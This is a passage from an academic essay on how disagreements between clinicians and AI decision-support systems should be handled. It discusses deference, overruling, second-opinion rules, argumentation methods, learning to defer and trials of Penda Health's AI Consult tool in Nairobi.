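Their example is a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan and adopts a specialist's opinion. They argue that if a system outperforms the specialist in the same ways that the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, it should have the specialist's role.

Bjerring and Busch are less in favour of doctors deferring to AI systems than this may suggest. They assume the first premise to see what would follow, and they mainly conclude that following opaque systems would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They also allow for exceptions, since a doctor may have practical know-how that no system can encode, or a patient may have a right to refuse AI-assisted care.

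The first premise depends on what information each side gets. One of Bjerring and Busch's own examples is a system for deciding which patients to refer for eye disease. Its error rate was 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. They acknowledge in a note that the difference shrank considerably when clinicians also had the patients' histories and notes. They reply that future systems will have more information than even expert humans. That may well be true of records and research papers, but less obviously true of what a patient tells Dr Parker in the emergency department.

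An AI that outperforms practitioners on average doesn't necessarily outperform every one of them. Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best clinicians in one of his experiments were more accurate than the AI when they worked alone. Working with it made them less accurate because they adopted some of its errors.

The second premise fails even when the system is better than the doctor. Suppose the system and the doctor in the worked example swap accuracy figures, so that the system is now more accurate. It finds no clot and the doctor finds one. If she defers completely, she will put the chance of a clot at 2.6% and send the patient home. But her own reading is still evidence, even though it is less accurate. If she combines both readings, and their errors are unrelated, she will again put the chance at 14%. That is above the treatment threshold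 of 10%, so the patient should be treated.

Bjerring and Busch argue persuasively that if the system already has everything the doctor knows and weighs it correctly, her opinion adds nothing and she loses nothing by deferring. The argument for deferring therefore depends on whether she has evidence that the system lacks, which she can often find out.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that very few medical AI outputs deserve to be treated as authoritative in the philosopher Keren's sense, in which an authority's opinion is a reason to disregard one's other evidence. Doctors nearly always have to combine the outputs with something else, though the paper mentions software that detects diabetic eye disease as an exception. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* separates authority from reliability for another reason, citing the view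 that medical authority also requires theoretical understanding and the practice of justifying decisions. That seems a fair description of a consultant's authority, but it gives a doctor no reason to ignore a reliable output, because evidence can be strong without coming from an authority.

In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) are more guarded, arguing that these algorithms bring trade-offs as well as improvements. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and a system that reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. Deferring to the system "would seem like a reasonable choice", since several expert clinicians' opinions probably went into training and testing the algorithm. But those clinicians may share a blind spot, in which case the algorithm will have learned it.

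Grote and Berens also worry about how doctors are affected when they expect an algorithm to contradict them. As Kempt and colleagues describe it, a doctor may become reluctant to suggest a rare disease if an algorithm she can't reason with is likely to propose something more common. Diagnosis could then get worse even if the algorithm is good. Grote and Berens conclude, as quoted in *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), that deference also blurs accountability and creates health risks for patients.

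### The case for overruling

Many guidelines take the opposite approach and keep a human "in the loop", with power over the final decision. The reasoning behind them is roughly this:

1. Only a moral agent can be responsible for a medical decision, and an AI system is not one.
2. Whoever is responsible for a decision must control it.
3. Therefore, the clinician must have the final say.
4. Therefore, when clinician and system disagree, the clinician's judgment should prevail.

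*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* defends the first premise by arguing that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI systems do none of these. Philosophers may dispute the first two for future systems, but the third is enough here because nobody can hold PE-TER to account.

The second premise is reasonable, but a right to override does not guarantee control. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality, says clinicians are becoming the "final filter" for AI outputs and notes that this arrangement depends on their being effective in that role. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that oversight can remain formally in place while clinicians increasingly defer to recommendations they have reasons to question.

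Overriding an AI tool also takes work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the flag, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and if the tool was right, the patient may come to harm. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, but it is easier to defend. A hospital that wants doctors to have real control has to make overriding a sensible option for a busy doctor.

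The argument fails at the step from the third claim to the fourth. A judge has the final say over a verdict, but that doesn't mean the judge should ignore a forensic expert. Similarly, Dr Parker may be entitled to reject PE-TER's recommendation even when doing so would be foolish. Pozzi and colleagues complain that the guidelines do not help with this. One international guideline calls for mechanisms that let people overrule predictions "when necessary", which leaves each user to decide when that is. A doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could comply with it while rejecting every recommendation from a good one.

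Their example of the danger comes from Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries on a rollercoaster after staff overruled a computerised safety system. They found little documentation of similar incidents in medicine. The rollercoaster question was also one of physical fact, whether there was a carriage on the track ahead. The example supports following a system on questions of that sort, which do not include Dr Parker's choice.

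Even so, the fourth claim has a lot of support. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that people should follow the physician when she and a well-tested, accurate algorithm differ about a treatment, while 8.4% agreed that they should follow the algorithm. In a separate question, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. The students answered in or before 2022, and their views may have changed as systems improved. The question was also about treatment, so they may have trusted the physician because they believed she knows the patient, rather than because they believed she reads scans better.

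### The second-opinion rule

Kempt and Nagel propose a compromise, which they call the rule of disagreement. If an autonomous system's diagnosis contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge, another physician must give a second opinion. If the two match, nobody has to do anything further. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A doctor who rejects a peer's diagnosis has to justify doing so.
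2. Peers can resolve their disagreements by exchanging reasons.
3. A system cannot exchange reasons or share responsibility.
4. Therefore, a second physician has to resolve a disagreement between a doctor and a system.

Without the rule, they argue, the doctor is in an unfair position. She can't dismiss the output, because it comes from an accurate system, and she can't challenge it either.

Kempt and Nagel offer an analogy in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague gives a different diagnosis, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor may not simply adopt this diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer answer for it. That is right, but a sensible doctor would still treat the colleague's opinion as strong evidence and examine the patient again. The analogy shows that someone living has to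 make the decision, which the first doctor can do.

The third premise is also out of date. In 2021, a diagnostic network gave the same output no matter how well a doctor argued against it. A language model can reply to the doctor's argument and change its recommendation, although it still can't share responsibility.

The rule does well in the worked example. Germany already requires a second reader in breast cancer screening. If a hospital wanted two opinions on all 10,000 scans, it would need 10,000 extra readings by doctors. Under the rule it would need them only for the 1,800 scans on which doctor and system disagree. The extra readings would also be informative. In the original dispute, with a 14% chance of a clot, a second doctor as good as the first would raise the chance to about 75% by finding a clot, or lower it to 1.7% by finding none. Both results settle the matter, whether the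 threshold is 10% or 25%. (This again assumes unrelated errors, and two doctors with the same training probably share some.)

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the rule should not apply to treatment decisions. Treatment for an embolism has to start promptly, and waiting for another doctor could harm the patient. A second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, such as thrombolytic drugs, adding a disagreement instead of resolving one. The first objection depends on staffing, because a colleague nearby can look at a scan within minutes. The second is more serious. If Dr Parker's colleague agrees with her on the facts but would accept more risk of bleeding, the patient learns little more than how another doctor weighs that risk.

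Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, frame the second opinion as a right. If the patient holds that right, they could use it even when doctor and system agree, which would be a practical advantage over Kempt and Nagel's version.

The rule also depends on the doctor making her diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel anticipate that some doctors will look at the output and then construct a diagnosis to fit it. They suggest professional ethics and a purely reactive system as safeguards. Such a system could, for example, hide its output until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis.

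There is some evidence that hiding an AI's output until clinicians have formed their own opinion may reduce accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. Average scores were 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, hiding the output at first lets a hospital record what its doctors think before they see it, which the hospital needs in order to measure how far their errors overlap with the system's.

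### Agreement and false confirmation

In *Agree to disagree*, a commentary on Kempt and Nagel's paper, Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue that agreement needs justifying too, whereas Kempt and Nagel treat it as settling the matter. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by discussing it. A doctor who counts a system's matching output as confirmation should be able to explain why it confirms the diagnosis.

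Jongsma and Sand use this point against the rule. If a second physician is needed when the doctor and the system disagree, because the doctor can't examine the system's reasons, one should also be needed when they agree. The hospital in the example would again need 10,000 extra readings, and the system would have saved no time.

They are right that agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs as much scrutiny as a disagreement. In the worked example, when the doctor and the system both find no clot, the chance that there is one is 0.4% if their errors are unrelated and 2.2% if their errors overlap. Both are far below the 14% that remained after the original disagreement. It would be sensible to have a second doctor review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and to enlarge the sample if it turns up many errors.

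Rosenbacke calls it false confirmation when a doctor and an AI agree and are both wrong. He told physicians to assume that an algorithm had been rigorously validated, but set its accuracy at 60%. When both were wrong, almost none of the physicians considered that they might be mistaken. Their first and final diagnoses were very strongly correlated (r = 0.91), and one physician remarked, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." Explanations of the AI's output made no difference, even when the listed risk factors conflicted with medical evidence.

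He estimates that false confirmations make up between 5% and 30% of diagnoses, based on the formula

$$\text{false confirmation}=(1-\text{AI accuracy})\times(1-\text{physician accuracy})$$

An AI that is right 60% of the time and a physician who is right 50% of the time would both be wrong in 20% of cases. The upper end of the range therefore applies to weak systems and weak doctors, and better systems would lower it.

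But multiplying the two error rates assumes that the errors are unrelated. In the worked example, the system is 86.4% accurate overall and the doctor 94%, so the formula gives about a 0.8% chance that both are wrong. When their errors overlap, both are wrong for 450 of the 10,000 patients, or 4.5%. If accurate systems and doctors tend to make mistakes on the same cases, Rosenbacke's method could understate the problem several times over.

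It is also unclear how much harm false confirmation adds. The doctor was wrong before seeing the AI's output, and Rosenbacke accepts that many of these errors would have happened without it. The output adds harm only if it stops her from doing something that would have exposed the mistake, such as ordering another test. Rosenbacke suspects that this happens and calls for further studies.

Interviews suggest the suspicion is plausible. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 11 of 20 professionals would be comfortable trusting an output that suggested a familiar course of action. One general practitioner would not double-check it, because that would remove the point of having the tool. *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) recommends that physicians decide before they consult an AI and that the software nudge them to question agreement. Deciding first would help a hospital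 find these errors later. However, Rosenbacke tested similar prompts to make physicians think again and reports that they did not appear to reduce the errors.

### Letting a disagreement stand

Pozzi and colleagues think the debate has wrongly focused on who should prevail. Deference, overruling and the second-opinion rule all assume that someone has to resolve the disagreement by establishing who has authority. In their view, a disagreement can instead be a sign of reasonable uncertainty, and doctors can use it as a reason to gather more evidence, repeat a test, revise the stage of a disease or change a dose. They conclude that no standard protocol should cover all cases, because the sources of disagreement vary so much and both sides can be wrong or partly right.

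In their example, PE-TER's recommendation leads Dr Parker to reconsider, and she chooses a short course of anticoagulants. They hold that she has not overruled PE-TER, because its output influenced her decision. This could be a good outcome, but only if a short course suits the patient, and the fact that it falls between the two recommendations is no evidence that it does. If monitoring is safe, even a short course exposes the patient to an unnecessary risk of bleeding. If monitoring isn't safe, a short course may be too little treatment.

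Even if a disagreement is treated as a difference of opinion, somebody still has to decide tonight whether the patient gets the drugs. Pozzi and colleagues fault the overruling guidelines for not telling clinicians when to overrule, but their own conclusion doesn't provide that direction either. An experienced doctor may cope well without a protocol, but a junior doctor on a night shift, facing a validated system and a possible complaint, will probably do whatever is easiest to defend.

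*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that medicine needs a structured procedure for these conflicts, and compares three options. Letting an algorithm adjudicate would be quick and consistent but might miss the context. A second physician would understand the context but take time and may be subjective. Sharing the decision with the patient respects autonomy, but patients can't reasonably be asked to judge between two sources of expertise they have no means of assessing. The paper adds that the choice depends on the clinical setting. This position is closer to Pozzi and colleagues' view than it first seems, because they object to using one protocol for every type of disagreement and could accept a procedure that begins by identifying the type.

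In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open which disagreements need resolving. The threshold formula suggests an answer for disputes about facts. Suppose a system puts the chance of a clot at 60%, a doctor puts it at 30% and the threshold for treatment is 10%. The patient should be treated on either estimate, so the disagreement doesn't need resolving. But in the original dispute, another reading would move the chance of a clot to 75% or 1.7%, and the right treatment depends on which. A hospital could make it a rule to get more evidence when it could change the decision and there is time to get it.

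Recent results further challenge the view that neither side should have priority. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone had the highest average score, 87%, although its lead was not statistically significant. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did in a set of 56, at 19.1% lower cost per case. It also describes a 2023 trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians made the adjustments.

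The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access, so the fourfold difference exaggerates the system's advantage over a doctor at work, but the finding that the system did better is still hard to dismiss. When a system has all the relevant evidence and has outperformed doctors on the same task, a doctor who overrules it without new information will usually make things worse, so she should give way. Adjusting insulin is a good candidate for this approach, because doctor and patient have already agreed on the target and a blood test shows whether they have reached it.

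The American Medical Association still describes AI as a support for physicians. In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, argues in response to the *JAMA* article that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. His argument does not answer the results on diagnosis, which is a task where accuracy matters a great deal. It is a better answer in cases like Dr Parker's, where the tests in which AI systems have done better do not measure what is in dispute.

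If PE-TER had the record of the old bleed and an ultrasound shows no clot in the legs, Dr Parker mostly faces a choice between two uncertain risks. PE-TER's past success with other patients is then a weak reason for her to change her mind, and the patient has little reason to accept her preference just because she is senior. Once the patient understands both risks, they have the best claim to decide which one to take.

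## Methods that let a system argue with an expert

PE-TER recommends the full dose whatever Dr Parker thinks, and it has no way to respond to her reasons. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to build systems that take the expert's view into account, either by commenting on it or working out when to leave the decision to the expert.

### Critiquing the expert's plan

Most early advice programs worked out a plan and presented it to the doctor. With a critiquing system, the doctor enters a plan and the program comments on it. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, which critiqued doctors' plans for anaesthetising patients and was used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists. Its main task was to find the risks in a plan and discuss the trade-offs between them.

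Langlotz and Shortliffe made a similar change to ONCOCIN, a program that advised cancer specialists on treatment. Doctors had complained about having to override its suggestion whenever they disagreed. In the new version, the doctor entered a treatment, and the program compared it with its own and commented only on differences that mattered.

If PE-TER worked this way, Dr Parker would enter "monitoring, no drugs". The system might reply that monitoring is reasonable for a patient at high risk of bleeding if there is no clot in the legs, but that the record contains no leg scan. She could then order the scan, which a recommendation of the full dose alone would not have prompted her to do.

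Asking for the doctor's plan first has the same advantages as hiding a system's output until the doctor has decided, and it also reduces unwanted advice. Doctors who tried TraumAID, a system for treating serious injuries, disliked its continuous display of the whole plan. *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal on such systems, sets out a design for commenting while the doctor is still developing the plan and carrying it out.

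Miller also expected legal advantages, because a critique does not tell a physician how to practise. *ATTENDING*, his main paper on the program, suggests that doctors may find this approach more acceptable. These were hopes rather than findings, and the legal advantage is doubtful because if Dr Parker goes ahead after a critique and the patient has a second clot, the record will show that the system had warned her about that plan.

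With this order, the comment may also come too late to be useful, after the doctor has settled on a plan. False confirmation remains a problem, because the program has no difference to comment on when it makes the same mistake as the doctor.

A critiquing system can represent a legal duty if its developers have written a rule for it, such as a reminder that a procedure needs written consent. It can also show a conflict of values, for example by pointing out that Dr Parker's plan accepts a higher risk of another clot to avoid a bleed, but it can't tell her which of the two the patient fears more.

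### Computational argumentation

Computational argumentation lets both sides reply, whereas a critique is usually a single comment. It represents a dispute as a set of claims, with links showing which claims attack or support others. Each claim has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and a rule calculates how the attacks and supports change it.

One such rule is DF-QuAD. It first combines all the attacks on a claim into one number, and does the same for the supports. Two arguments of strengths $v_1$ and $v_2$ combine to

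$$v_1+v_2-v_1v_2$$

If the claim starts at $v_0$, the combined attacks are $v^-$ and the combined supports are $v^+$, its final strength is

$$\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v^--v^+) & \text{if } v^-\ge v^+\\[4pt] v_0+(1-v_0)\,(v^+-v^-) & \text{if } v^-<v^+\end{cases}$$

The stronger side therefore moves the claim part of the way towards 0 or 1.

Suppose the claim "give the full dose" starts with a strength of 0.5, and the system recommends the dose if the final strength is above 0.5. The argument that anticoagulants prevent further clots (0.8) supports the claim, and the argument that the patient has bled before (0.7) attacks it. The support is stronger by 0.1, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

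Dr Parker now adds a second attack, with a strength of 0.6, arguing that kidney disease makes bleeding more likely. The two attacks combine to 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.42 = 0.88, which is 0.08 more than the support. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, and the system no longer recommends the full dose.

The table shows what would happen if she made a different argument instead. All the strengths are invented.

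| Dr Parker's argument | Supports | Attacks | "Give the full dose" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Kidney disease makes bleeding more likely (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The evidence that the drugs prevent clots comes from patients with larger clots (0.6, against the supporting argument) | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| The old bleed again, in different words (0.7) | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.445 |
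| The patient has refused the drugs (1.0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

One strength of the method, shown in the third row, is that Dr Parker can attack the system's reason directly and anyone can see afterwards which argument changed the result. But the fourth row shows that she can also win by repeating herself, because the rule treats every argument as new. Somebody has to check that two arguments don't make the same point.

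The last row is the most worrying because a competent patient's refusal should rule out the drugs, but it only lowers the claim to 0.40. If the claim had started at 0.9, the refusal would have left it at 0.72, and the system would still recommend the full dose. Legal duties, like this refusal, often set limits that no amount of benefit can outweigh, and DF-QuAD cannot express such limits.

A single number can also hide a disagreement about values. The 0.7 for the old bleed combines how likely another bleed is with how bad it would be for this patient. Dr Parker and the patient might agree on the first and disagree on the second, but they would see only that one of them had entered a higher number. Entering the two separately would help them see where they disagree.

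### Exchanges between simulated people and machines

Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, designed a procedure for resolving disagreements between a machine and a human. Each starts with a private set of arguments and their own rating of each argument's strength. They take turns adding arguments to a shared set, attacking or supporting those already there, and both recalculate the strengths as they learn new arguments. The conflict is resolved when they reach the same verdict on the original claim.

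They tested the procedure only on simulated agents. For each dispute, they generated 30 random arguments and gave each side 15. They ran 1,000 disputes for each version of the machine. In all the versions below, the simulated human had a confirmation bias, which means it gave the machine's arguments less weight than it otherwise would have.

| What the machine does | Weight it gives the human's new arguments | Conflicts resolved | Of these, human adopted the machine's view |
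| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up to four arguments at once, with no reply from the human | — | 8.6% | 100% |
| Gives its strongest argument each turn | 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% |
| Gives its strongest argument each turn | 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% |
| Gives its strongest argument each turn | 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% |
| Gives the argument it expects to have most effect each turn | 0.5 | 48.4% | 41.5% |

The first version resolved few conflicts. Like most explanations in use today, it appears once and allows no reply. Choosing the argument expected to have the most effect worked better than choosing the strongest one, for the same reason that Dr Parker did better by attacking the system's support than by adding another attack on the dose.

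Most of the improvement came from machines changing their positions. When the machine gave the human's arguments full weight, it resolved over half of the conflicts, but the human accepted its view in only about a fifth of those. The simulation had no correct answers, so a high resolution rate doesn't mean that the better side won. A developer who aimed for the highest rate would end up with a machine that concedes too easily.

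Rago and colleagues assume that both sides are honest and agree about which arguments attack which. They also assume that somebody has already produced arguments that represent the machine's reasoning. This is a big assumption for a neural network, since the arguments might be as unfaithful as any other post-hoc explanation.

Language models make some of this easier. A model can read Dr Parker's note, list her arguments and propose links between them, so she would not have to enter numbers during a shift. A developer can also have the model write arguments for and against a treatment, then use a rule such as DF-QuAD to calculate the recommendation from them. The arguments would be the grounds for the recommendation, because changing them would change the result. But the model would still determine which arguments to include and how strong to make them, and it would be as hard as before to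 check why.

### Rules with priorities

Legal rules are easier to represent without numbers. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) turns written rules into arguments, some of which defeat others. For example, the rule that an emergency vehicle may cross the line at a red light defeats the rule that a driver may not. Each argument comes with a test of whether it applies, so only an emergency vehicle can use the exception. Two parties in conflict take turns making arguments until one has no reply.

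In this kind of system, a patient's refusal could defeat every argument for the drugs, however strong the medical case. Raymond and colleagues' approach therefore suits legal duties with clear conditions. It is less suitable for a duty to take "reasonable" care, because there is no simple test for whether a doctor has met it.

The procedure can also show that a conflict of values consists of different priorities applied to the same arguments. Raymond and colleagues give an example in which ambulances have priority over fire engines, and point out that reversing the priority gives a different set of rules with the same arguments. The patient and Dr Parker could likewise accept all the same arguments but rank bleeding and clotting differently. The procedure cannot resolve this difference, because it requires everyone to share one ranking from the start.

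Thirty-five students and staff at the University of Cambridge tested the explanations in a game, moving across a grid among eight computer-controlled agents. Whenever two paths crossed, the rules determined who had to give way. Each participant played with two, four or nine rules. They played one round with the rules and relevant facts, and another with hints that also gave the reasons for the outcome.

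The hints helped most with nine rules, where players scored higher and had fewer collisions. With two rules, players scored worse with the hints than without, and six of the eleven said the hints were not useful. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because reading an explanation only slows down people who can easily apply the rules themselves. The software carried out the exchange in the background and the players never argued with the agents, so the study is better evidence about when to explain a rule than about how to settle a dispute.

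### Learning to defer

Another approach is to avoid the argument by deciding in advance who should handle each case. In learning to defer, a developer trains a model to answer some cases and hand over the ones that an expert handles better. The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model and the expert do together:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\;\ell(h(x),y)+\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\;\big(\ell(m,y)+c\big)\Big]$$

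Here *x* is the information about a case, *y* is the correct answer, *h(x)* is the model's answer and *m* is the expert's. The rule *r(x)* is 0 when the model decides the case and 1 when the expert does. The function *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong answer, *c* is the cost of the expert's time, and 𝔼 means the average over all cases. Only one of the two terms counts for each case, depending on who decides it.

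If every error costs 1, the best rule is to hand over a case when the expert's chance of error plus *c* is lower than the model's chance of error. (In practice, developers minimise a smoother formula, because the training procedure can't handle a sudden jump from 0 to 1.)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, with these invented error rates:

| Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
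| 800 sharp | 24 (3%) | 40 (5%) |
| 200 blurred | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| All 1,000 | 64 | 60 |

If the model handles the sharp scans and the doctor reads the blurred ones, they make 24 + 20 = 44 errors, fewer than either would make alone. The doctor also reads only a fifth of the scans, and the arrangement requires no explanation or persuasion.

The formula assumes that the expert will perform as she did in the training data. If a junior doctor is on duty and misreads 25% of the blurred scans, the total rises to 24 + 50 = 74 errors, which is worse than using the model alone. Even the same doctor's error rate may change, since she would now read only difficult scans and would know that the model had passed each one to her.

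It also needs a correct answer for every training case. A hospital can usually establish whether a scan shows a clot, but not whether a choice of treatment like Dr Parker's was correct. A developer who used the majority opinion of specialists instead would train the model to treat unusual but defensible decisions as errors.

The method does not require the model to have all the information the expert has. For example, the model might learn that doctors do better with patients who have bled before, perhaps because the doctors talk to them, even if it has no record of those conversations.

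Learning to defer can represent one kind of legal duty well. If the law requires a human to make a certain decision, the developer can make the model hand over every such case, whatever the error rates. But the method does not cover a duty to give reasons or hear objections. The model is no longer a decision-support system for the cases it keeps, so a hospital would need some other way for a doctor to step in. Developers can express values only through the penalties they set. They could penalize a missed clot nine times as heavily as a false alarm, but that ratio would apply to every patient.

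### AI Consult in Nairobi

The critiquing approach has since had a large test with a language model. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the clinics' AI Consult software. It sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a model that is now old, and displays the result as a traffic light:

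- Green means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious safety problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The model returns the colour with a reason and a suggested action. If the clinician changes the notes or the plan, the model checks them again. The clinician always makes the final decision.

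Penda's earlier version required clinicians to click a button for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits. In the new version, Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs the check whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes. Penda also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning appeared.

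Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Between January and April 2025, the comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 without it. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

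The table gives results for the main period, which began in March. The error rates are approximate and are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

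These are substantial improvements, although about half of the visits with the tool still had a treatment error. The size of the benefit is uncertain because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. They also judged the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

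At first, clinicians did not respond much to the warnings. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning still in place, about the same as in the group that could not see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool, compared with 13.0 without it.

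Penda used the share of visits left in red as its main measure of success. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't distinguish ignored warnings from well-founded rejections. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections even after the clinician had explained in the notes that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down, which is a sound argument for an injection. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. Some may have accepted warnings they should have rejected.

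The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red, 35% of those left in yellow and 21% of those left in green, so the colours carried some information. But they also found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green light for treatment, so a clinician who took green to mean that the plan was sound would often have been wrong.

Each group had one death that correct use of the tool might have prevented. In the group without the tool, the patient was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the software had silently produced several red warnings. Running it silently made the comparison possible, but it also meant that Penda had warnings on file that no clinician had received.

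### A randomised trial of the same tool

The first study found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, but about 60% of them did not respond. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the effect on patients more carefully in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Their trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, and the results appeared in June 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to a hospital, a missed diagnosis and death.

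Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. It was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

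As in the first study, physicians gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with this result. The lack of an effect on patients is consistent with it, since about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure. Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. The child might well have seemed fine for the next 14 days if she had missed it.

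A panel of Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated about 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Even if every complete rejection was unjustified, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. An override rate would not have counted any of these. The most common problem seems to have been clinicians acting on part of a good warning and ignoring the rest.

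Harmful advice can also end up in a clinician's final notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when the clinics were using the earlier version. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 records, the tool's advice fully removed a risk that had been in the clinician's first notes. Penda's own audit of the earlier version had found no unsafe advice in 100 random cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well under one in a thousand, so the two sets of reviewers probably used different standards for harm. A hospital that audits its own system should publish the standard it uses.

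### Duties and values behind a traffic light

Penda could in principle add legal duties to AI Consult, since it writes the system's instructions in ordinary language and already includes summaries of clinical guidelines. For example, it could add that a certain treatment requires a guardian's consent, and the model could show a red light if the notes did not mention that consent. But missing consent, missing vital signs and a dangerous prescription would all produce the same red light, so the clinician would have to read the explanation to find out whether she was breaking the law or might reasonably disagree. A separate signal for legal requirements would make this clear, and she should not be able to dismiss it in the same way as medical advice.

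Conflicts of values are harder, because the model has only what the clinician writes down. In one of Korom and colleagues' examples, a red warning leads a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. This follows the guidelines and helps slow the spread of resistant bacteria, but the patient may have come in wanting the drug. They found that 7.9% of patients went elsewhere for care after receiving inappropriate medication, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. They suggest that patients were judging their care partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. In such a case, the model and the clinician may agree about the evidence, but the clinician still has to explain to a disappointed patient why she is not prescribing the drug.

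## When a system should hold its position against an expert

AI Consult reviews the notes again whenever a clinician changes them, so she can clear a red warning by adding a fact that resolves it. If she could also clear it by writing that she was sure of her plan, the software would no longer be a check on her.

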